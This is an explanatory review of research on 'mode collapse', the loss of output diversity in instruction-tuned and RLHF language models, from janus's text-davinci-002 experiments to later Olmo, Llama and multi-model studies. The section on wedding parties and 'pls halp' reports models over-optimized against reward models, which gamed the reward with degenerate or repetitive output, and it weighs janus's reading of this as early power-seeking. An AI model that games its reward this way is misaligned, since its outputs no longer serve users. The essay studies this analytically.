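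The evasive reply was less common than the post suggested. One reader said the post had led them to expect it about 90% of the time. Another gave the model only the question and recorded how its answers began. "Yes" had a probability of 38%, "There" (as in "There is no simple answer") had 36%, and "B" (as in "Bugs are real") had 12%. About half the replies were therefore straightforward, and asking for a clear and concise answer raised that share above 95%. The probabilities for the bare question give the opening word an entropy of at least 1.8 bits, nearly twice that of a fair coin. Most of the variation was in how the reply began, and the opening nearly determined the rest.

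janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each number about 1%. The probabilities from davinci were close to that, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Small changes to the prompt usually left its top choice alone. Completely different prompts often changed it, though usually only to 33 or 42, and the top number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

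Imitation could explain some of this, because people are bad at choosing random numbers and a good predictor of people should reproduce their biases. So janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The model still leaned towards the highest number, and in one reader's test with a six-sided die it gave 6 a probability of more than 73%. When the prompt looked like Python code being run in an interpreter, the model's numbers were fairly evenly spread, more so than davinci's. The spread was much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat. The model could evidently still produce a flat distribution, but not in formats that resembled its instruction training.

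A difference in base models probably doesn't explain the contrast, because janus found that random numbers generated by code-davinci-002, the likely base model for text-davinci-002, usually looked much like davinci's.

Question-and-answer prompts and instructions caused the most repetition, but janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to unfamiliar kinds of text after trying to write fiction with the model. The prompt was a "greentext", a story in short lines in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer hired by Google's chat model LaMDA. The narrator kept leaving when the story had barely started. Few of OpenAI's training examples can have looked like this, so janus gave up the explanation that the model had memorized a diplomatic answer to controversial questions. Megan Kinniment had noticed something similar in June 2022, when the same model tended towards the phrase "I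 caught the fish" in response to prompts for Morse code.

Better prompts could sometimes undo the loss of diversity. Riley Goodside, who posted his experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, had concluded that the model had not learned what letters look like, since it described them all with the same few rectangles and lines. janus recognized the style of text-davinci-002 and added example descriptions to the prompt, each taking a different approach. The model then described letters fairly accurately, so its default answers had not shown everything it could do.

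### Higher temperatures and edited replies

Some people told janus that all this was just an effective drop in temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before a program draws the next token. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more probable. If OpenAI's training had only had the same effect as lowering the temperature, raising it would restore the old variety.

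At a temperature of 1.4, janus saw little difference. At 1.9, the text soon became nonsensical, but until the first nonsensical token it stayed close to the usual reply that there is no universal answer. To see how this can happen, suppose that one token has a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative has 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | Most likely token | Sensible alternative | Nonsensical tokens together |
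|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 94% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41% | 3.7% | 55% |

As the temperature rises from 1.4 to 1.9, the sensible alternative gains almost no probability, while nonsense takes over. janus showed results at only two settings above 1, too few to rule out a better one between them. But the random-number results also suggest that changing the temperature wouldn't restore the base model's distribution. Temperature never alters the order of the tokens, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to the base model's.

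janus then edited replies halfway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. Changing one word in a reply about bugs led to a slightly different middle and almost the same ending. In a bolder edit, janus made the reply say that people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The final sentence was word for word the original one, that it is up to the individual to decide. It took several more edits before one reply ended with the view that bugs are probably real, and even there the model gave its tokens very high probabilities. janus called these recurring endings attractors, after the states to which a physical system returns when something disturbs it, and had found nothing comparable in the base model, even at low temperatures.

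### An agent or a habit?

A base model with an incomplete prompt spreads its probability over many possible situations. In janus's experiments, text-davinci-002 gave nearly all its probability to one specific outcome and almost none to most continuations that made sense, including accurate and harmless ones. janus wrote that this resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but added that the observation's significance was still unclear.

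The attractors are the best evidence for this reading, because an agent with a goal gets back on course after a disturbance. But such an agent also adapts its methods to the new circumstances, and the bug replies showed little of that. One commenter pointed out that the second statement always just contrasted with the first, and that neither affected the conclusion. If the model had been aiming for "it is up to the individual", one would expect the edited replies to argue for it. Instead, they read like a template with janus's insertion in the middle.

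Christiano thought there was a simpler explanation. OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to do what users asked rather than sample from the many ways a text could continue. He thought much of fine-tuning consists of the model learning to stick with the answers it would give at temperature 0, since those are most likely to be correct or reasonable. This general tendency would carry over to stories about lawyers without the network learning a new kind of algorithm.

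OpenAI's practice makes this plausible. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled all their models at temperature 0 for the final human evaluation, which worked better than higher temperatures. If people rate the most likely answer highest, training on their ratings will favour it. The random numbers fit this explanation less well, since a model that had only learned to repeat the base model's first choice should have said 42, not 97. Christiano acknowledged that training did something slightly more sophisticated than scaling everything up.

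Other commenters thought the simulator account could explain the observations. In their view, the model was still simulating, but its training had made one bland and evasive kind of speaker far more likely than any other. Neither they nor janus had an experiment that could distinguish this from the model having a goal.

### The correction

On 19 November 2022, eleven days after publishing the original post, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. OpenAI had trained it with FeedME, a supervised method, so the main evidence for blaming mode collapse on reinforcement learning had come from a model trained another way.

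In a correction at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described telling dozens of people over a period of months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting. The behaviour had also made janus more confident, because reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy, so the model's low entropy seemed to be a result of it. That inference fails if another kind of training has the same effect. A LessWrong moderator who had featured the post as evidence of what RLHF does to language models later wrote that they probably wouldn't have done so if they had known about the error.

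janus left the observations standing, and rightly, since they never depended on the training method. RLHF may still have shaped the behaviour indirectly, through the earlier models that wrote FeedME's samples. One commenter on the *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* thought this likely, and expected more attractors from RLHF because an early bias can reinforce itself when a model trains on its own outputs. Testing the idea would have required models with known training data.

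### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which really was an RLHF model, later that November. In March 2023 Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. On janus's original prompt for a random integer, text-davinci-002 collapsed to 97 but text-davinci-003 did not. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two.

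The test had several weaknesses. Conjecture first used davinci as the base model, and replaced it with code-davinci-002 only after readers pointed out the mistake. With the right base model, the contrast was less striking, because code-davinci-002's entropy wasn't far below the other models' on any prompt. On the "uniformly at random" prompt, text-davinci-002 apparently didn't answer with a number from 0 to 100, which spoils the comparison. OpenAI's API also reported probabilities for only the top few tokens, so the entropies had wide error bars.

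Four prompts are a small sample, and two of them imitated a Python session and a shell command. Those two were unlikely to reveal a collapse, since janus had already found that text-davinci-002's numbers were fairly evenly spread in a Python session.

A reader who ran similar checks also found that text-davinci-003's random integers were closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The die prompt gave no usable result because text-davinci-003 put almost no probability on any number from 1 to 6 and a lot on an "X" or a blank to fill in.

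The result for the lawyer story was more damaging to the original post. Conjecture sampled ten continuations from the base davinci model at temperature 0.3. Someone left in six of them, and three others repeated the same few lines. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because a temperature of 0.3 makes any model more repetitive, but it suggests that the prompt itself made a character likely to leave early. janus had no comparable count for base models on this prompt.

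*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* attributed its findings to the KL penalty, which keeps an RLHF model's entropy near the base model's and is absent from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But in OpenAI's published procedure, the penalty can't restore variety that instruction tuning has already removed.

Conjecture also argued that samples from RLHF models probably didn't cause text-davinci-002's collapse, since text-davinci-003 hadn't collapsed. But OpenAI released text-davinci-002 months before text-davinci-003, so the samples used to train the earlier model must have come from even older models, which may have behaved quite differently.

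Conjecture claimed only that RLHF's effect on output diversity was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers believed, and that it knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning. It acknowledged that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published around the same time, did show lower entropy after RLHF, and that over-optimized models were clearly narrower.

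### Sameness across whole poems

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3's poetry since its release, ranked davinci as the most diverse of the GPT-3 models and text-davinci-003 as the least. He had spent a few hours generating waka, a classical form of Japanese verse, and couldn't get one usable poem from text-davinci-003 because everything sounded like a greeting card. ChatGPT was worse, and kept producing rhymed verse that it labeled as unrhymed. Text-davinci-002 varied its topics easily and even switched to other forms.

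He thought Conjecture had measured the wrong thing. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, a model can have many choices at each token and still end every story the same way.

The average entropy per token can barely change even when a model's stories all start to end the same way. Suppose that a model writes stories of 200 tokens with an average entropy of 2 bits per token, or 400 bits per story, and that the stories have ten equally likely kinds of ending. The choice of ending accounts for 3.3 of those bits. If the model starts using only one kind of ending but otherwise varies as much as before, its average entropy falls from 2 bits per token to 1.98. That drop would be hard to see on a chart, though a reader would notice the repeated ending within five stories. Conjecture measured the entropy of only a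 single token, the number itself.

Gwern suggested comparing whole samples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar texts close together. The Conjecture researcher who replied had already tried this with an OpenAI model and given up because the model placed very similar completions far apart. The researcher also denied claiming that mode collapse wasn't real.

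Gwern's own evidence was thin. He relied on his impressions as an experienced user and gave no counts, and he admitted he hadn't worked enough with code-davinci-002, the proper base model, to have an opinion about it. At first he found it easy to prompt GPT-4 out of its default style, but he later decided he had been too optimistic.

His point about rhyme has some firmer support. In 2023 Sawicki and colleagues tried to get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write like Walt Whitman, who was known for unrhymed verse. Even when the prompt contained 17 of Whitman's poems, only about 25% of the results broke away from rhyme and regular stanzas. They had no base model for comparison, but a model that continued the prompt faithfully would rarely have rhymed. Post-trained models could therefore fail badly at imitating whole poems, even with plenty of examples.

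In a later note, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern argued that the narrowing persists because post-training improves the default answer, which everyone sees, while the loss of diversity is visible only across many outputs.

### Wedding parties and "pls halp"

Two older cases did involve reinforcement learning. Christiano told janus about one of them, which he remembered from his time at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model continued any story it was given until it reached a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

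janus thought the section break might be an early form of power-seeking, because it freed the model from the constraints of the earlier text and left it more options. A simpler account is available. The reward covered the whole completion, so a new story with a wedding in it could score well immediately, without any plan beyond the end of the text. Christiano supposed that the sentiment model was a weak one, more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which made a wedding the best continuation of any story. An instruction-following model, by contrast, gets its reward for addressing the user's request, so different prompts lead it to different answers. That would explain why text-davinci-002 had many local attractors and the sentiment model a single global one.

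The story is an anecdote, and janus qualified the retelling with "something like this". OpenAI published no samples or counts and had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. As far as Christiano knew, it never looked into the matter further. The model was also rewarded for cheerfulness rather than for answers that users preferred.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. They described the KL penalty as partly an entropy bonus that keeps the model from "collapsing to a single mode". They varied the penalty to optimize some models more heavily than others, then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to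 the labelers' preferences.

An appendix contains eight post summaries from one of the over-optimized models. The posts describe different troubles, including a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a search for work, but all eight summaries follow one template. The fridge summary opens with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and later mentions a reasonable compromise offer, followed by three question marks. Every summary contains the misspelling "negatively effecting", some version of "thoghtwise" and the insult "dumbass", and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still roughly convey what each post is about.

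The over-optimized summarizer failed in a different way from text-davinci-002. Any one of text-davinci-002's evasive bug replies could have come from a cautious person, and only the repetition distinguished them from human answers. The summarizer's output was unlike human text both within individual summaries and across them, as one would expect when prediction no longer constrains the search for high scores.

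It had also moved extraordinarily far from its starting point. The samples come from a model that Stiennon and colleagues label "KL 250", after its divergence from the supervised model. If one draws $n$ summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which for 2,048 draws is only 6.6. Under a normal penalty nothing so strange happened, and labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. The appendix is therefore good evidence of what unrestrained optimization can do, but poor evidence about the RLHF models that OpenAI released.

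### The cause of the narrowing

Supervised training was enough to produce the confident templates, recurring endings and favourite random number that had alarmed janus. Some of those habits may have come from RLHF models through their samples, but in that case imitation alone was enough to pass them on. Gwern's note describes the same thing happening on a larger scale, with models that never went through RLHF picking up ChatGPT's narrow style because so many people use it to write and rate training data.

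The summaries clearly show that reinforcement learning can narrow a model much further when developers apply too much of it. The evidence from these models about RLHF at ordinary strength conflicts. Text-davinci-003 seemed less collapsed than text-davinci-002 when generating random numbers, but more collapsed when writing poems. Both results could be correct, since a model may spread its probability evenly over integers and still write much the same poem each time. Since the two models' training data also differed, neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

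The correction weakens janus's inference about agency more than it weakens the observations. Attractors and extreme confidence had seemed to be signs of training on outcomes, but they appeared in a model whose final training included no reinforcement learning, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. So when a chat model keeps returning to the same answer, this is evidence that its output no longer matches the spread of human writing, but very weak evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

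## How far do later chat models depart from human text?

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models differed in both training data and method, so outsiders could not tell which training stage had made their answers less varied. Researchers have since trained their own models stage by stage, or used open models whose developers publish the model from each stage. Some of their studies measure diversity, or how much a model's answers differ from one another. Others compare the answers with what people write or do. Both kinds are necessary, because a model that produced random letters would score high on diversity without resembling a person.

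### From supervised training to RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions, and tested them after supervised training and after RLHF, a comparison the GPT-3 models had not allowed. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs but gave much less diverse answers to any one prompt. Answers to different prompts also became more alike, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a larger study of the same problem.

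*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analyzed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models using the literary concept of the implied author, the writer a reader imagines behind a text. Successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as a wide range of implied authors. This loss of human range matters more for the simulator account than a favorite random number does. But the models came from the same family as those in the earlier disputes, so the result can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

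### The loss at each stage

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Llama 3.1, Meta's open base model, with versions of the same model that had gone through Tulu 3, an open training recipe with three stages. The first stage is instruction tuning. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning.

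In one test, the models played hide and seek. The model chose a hiding place, and a program with access to the model's probabilities searched the likeliest spot. The models also played rock paper scissors against a similar opponent, for 500 games of ten rounds each. In both games the best defense is to choose at random. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 71.4 at hide and seek and 0 at rock paper scissors.

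| Game and model size | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek, 8 billion parameters | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |
| Rock paper scissors, 8 billion | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |

In hide and seek, instruction tuning lowered scores more than any other stage. In rock paper scissors, DPO lowered them at least twice as much as instruction tuning did. The final reinforcement learning stage lowered the small model's score by about five more points in each game and made little difference to the large model's.

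West and Potts also ran poetry contests among the 70-billion-parameter models, in which people compared random pairs of four-line poems. In all four contests, the base model wrote the most original poem and a tuned model wrote the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Each contest had only 15 poems, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests how training on preferences could make poems blander without anyone intending it.

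Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed study of where in training diversity is lost. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its data and intermediate stages, on 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the model's lines, Think and Instruct, go through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

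| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest drop in diversity came during supervised training, which used log loss, the same loss that trains a base model to match the full spread of human writing. The Think line's supervised data consist of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A network that faithfully imitates two similar models will produce text about as narrow as theirs. So after this stage the Think model was still an imitator, but of other language models rather than people.

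The Instruct line began from the Think model after its supervised stage and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost, then lost much of it again in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data, more than the method, determines where the loss occurs. Their evidence is a comparison of two existing training lines that differ in several ways, including their starting points, and they write cautiously that the loss "co-varies" with the data.

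RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity although its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. This is compatible with the theory that reward without a penalty leads to a single answer, because the theory describes the end of training and the RL-Zero models were far from that point. They answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

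Other studies disagree about which stage is worse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, in an older Olmo model writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Because the stage with the larger effect changed with model size, it seems unlikely that one stage is the main cause in general.

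Supervised training doesn't have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the diversity of models' outputs with that of the data they were supposed to match. The outputs were too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning could move them towards the target in either case. Log loss should have this effect if the training text has the right spread. But a method can rely on imitation and still narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can see a correct solution. On science questions, its first answers were accurate, but further attempts rarely solved questions it had missed, while a model trained with GRPO kept improving with more attempts.

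Both preference training and instruction tuning seem to move chat models away from human text. The evidence for preference training comes from Kirk and colleagues' experiments, the rock paper scissors games and the larger of the two older Olmo models. The Think line, hide and seek and the smaller Olmo model point to instruction tuning, at least with the data developers now use for it.

### How much of the lost variety was worth having

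A base model's answers differ from one another partly because many of them are wrong. To separate the removal of wrong answers from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained, so post-training had mainly removed bad code. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did.

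In story writing, where there is no correct answer, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. But a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied. The Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader who looks only for repeated phrases would therefore miss how similar the stories are, much as Gwern had argued about poems.

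Narrowing was clearly harmful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers normally improves accuracy, because wrong answers vary more than correct ones. On TruthfulQA it made every model less accurate, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. When they made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points, but the answers were as uniform as before on nearly every task, so the narrowing was in the weights.

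### Different models with the same answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found much less variety across chat models than there would be if each had narrowed towards its own favorite answers. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind that people send to chatbots, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They then compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same direction and values near 0 mean unrelated texts.

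When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. A sampling method meant to increase variety helped only a little, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

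Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these figures mean little without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Almost any two texts on the same topic would look alike by that standard. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8.

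The effect remains after this correction, but it is smaller. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale. They do so in a version of *Artificial Hivemind* whose wording differs from what Schaeffer and colleagues quote.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the best-known example, the claim that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time gave two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. They relabeled answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found that 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant idea rather than two, which is hardly more reassuring. Answers about time were also unusually uniform compared with those about the other eleven topics they tested.

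Neither study had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a faithful imitator would do it often, and nobody can tell whether 90% is a collapse without knowing how often people do it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The two studies also didn't measure how much of the similarity comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on one another's output, but they couldn't check this.

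### Raters' preference for familiar text

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the ratio between the starting probabilities of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters systematically favor the more conventional one. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, a reward model will learn it from them.

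Zhang and colleagues measure how conventional an answer is by its probability under a base model. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the optimum under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The bias term contributes a factor of $\pi_0^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the starting probability to give

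$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is above 1, and answers that were already common gain probability at the expense of the rest. Unbiased raters would leave the tied cat names Felix and Olive at 3:2. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, $\gamma$ is 2, the ratio becomes 9:4, and Felix gets 69% of the probability that the two names share. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.5 and $\beta$ stays at 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6 and Felix gets 92%. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

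To test whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* reports estimates of $\alpha$ of 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they are based on the average probability per token, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer.

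The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may also assign higher probability to clear writing. If so, part of $\alpha$ reflects real quality. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the lost diversity the bias accounts for. Zhang and colleagues call the bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but the Think line of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its diversity before any preference training.

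The formula predicts that, among equally good answers, the trained model's most common answer should be the same as the base model's. This held in West and Potts's test of random integers from 0 to 10, where the tuned models strongly favored 7, the base model's most common answer by a small margin. The prediction failed for text-davinci-002, which favored 97 where its predecessor had slightly favored 42. A bias towards familiar text can't explain that change, because it can only strengthen a preference the base model already has.

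### Asking for five answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. If someone asks a narrowed model for a joke about coffee, the most typical response is one particular joke, but if they ask for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied list. The researchers call this method verbalized sampling and argue that the list approximates the spread of answers the model learned in pretraining.

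The test covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The scores in the table are averages over several chat models, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 100 (unrelated answers).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
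| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, while quality stayed about the same. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and asking for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 1% increased diversity further. People who rated pairs of outputs also found them more different, and their ratings for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 on a four-point scale.

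Most of the gain, though, comes from asking for five answers, which accounts for about 59% of the improvement in stories, 66% in poems and 89% in jokes. Asking for probabilities adds some more, but an independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from it. The paper compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 84% when asked for probabilities as well. A small Llama model did about equally well either way.

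Such lists also may not reproduce the base model's spread. A list can cover many possibilities without having the statistics of independent samples, because a model writing five jokes in a row has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. When West and Potts asked models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in one reply, the numbers were spread much more evenly overall than when they asked for one at a time. But the tuned models' sequences most often had no repeats, while a truly random sequence of ten usually has about three, as the base model's did.

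Even so, the results are strong evidence that much of the lost variety is missing only from the default answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar when they reworded requests for metaphors, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this could have been chance.

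### Grammar and style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) compared models' text with text by people, which none of the measurements above does. They gave language models the openings of human-written texts, in genres such as news, fiction and academic prose, and asked for continuations. They then compared the continuations with what the human writers had written next, using a list of grammatical and rhetorical features that the linguist Douglas Biber had developed to tell genres apart.

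The tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose whatever the genre. They used present participial clauses (as in "she left the room, closing the door behind her") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o also used some words, including "tapestry" and "camaraderie", more than a hundred times as often as the human writers did.

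The base versions of Llama 3 were closer to the human texts than the instruction-tuned versions, and larger models were not reliably closer than smaller ones. This is the most direct evidence that post-training makes ordinary prose less like human prose. It doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible, because Meta's instruction-tuned models went through both supervised training and DPO. The prompt supplied several hundred words in the author's style, and a good imitator would have kept to that style, though the tuned models may have been behaving as assistants and not trying to continue the text.

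### Passing for a person

People can still find a tuned model very convincing when someone tells it whom to imitate. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the original three-party version of the test. A judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

When the prompt described a young, rather introverted character who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. Without the character description, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges chose GPT-4o without it 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

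These models were all post-trained, so post-training had not removed the ability to sound like a person, though it had made a different voice the default. No base model was included, and one might well have done worse, because only the prompt would lead it to hold a conversation and write just one side of it.

The 73% also doesn't show that GPT-4.5's text has the same distribution as human text. Judges would be unable to tell a perfect imitator from the real participant, so they would choose it half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 more often because they found its performance more human than the human's, which shows skill at convincing judges.

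*Verbalized Sampling* comes closer to testing the distribution itself. Zhang and colleagues used about a thousand real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. They had models play the person being persuaded and compared the models' donations with the real ones. When the models considered several possible replies at each turn, their donations were spread more like people's than when they gave a single reply, and some of the characters they played now resisted or changed their minds. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that GPT-4.1 with this method matched a much smaller Llama model trained on the real conversations. The models' language was still harder to read than people's.

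Fine-tuning can also make a model more humanlike. After supervised training on replies by real people, the small Llama model imitated them about as well as far larger assistants did.

### Predicting human choices and reading

Social scientists have hoped to use language models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents. Gwern warned in *Generative AI mode collapse* that narrowed models would lose the ability to simulate diverse populations. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for this by comparing nine models' answer probabilities with the public's answers to American opinion polls. OpenAI's models with human-feedback training were generally less representative than the base models. Text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, though the country was divided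 on the question. This result covers only the model's default answers, not its range, since a model may answer differently when a prompt describes a respondent.

Reading times can test how closely a model resembles people without relying on the model's descriptions of itself. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model whose probabilities resemble human expectations should predict where they slow down. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024) used this test to compare base and instruction-tuned models in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*. The tuned models' probabilities were often worse at predicting reading times. Prompting the models to process sentences in a more human way helped somewhat, but they still did worse than small base models. Preference training changes which words a model is likely to write, and this apparently makes its probabilities a poorer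 guide to what people expect to read.

Randomness is the main case where a tuned model behaves more like a person than its base does. People asked for a random number tend to say 7, and people writing a random sequence avoid repeating themselves. West and Potts found both habits in the tuned models and much less of either in the base model, whose numbers were closer to random. The tuned models also became more predictable after winning or drawing a round of rock paper scissors than after losing one, much as people tend to grow more confident after a good result.

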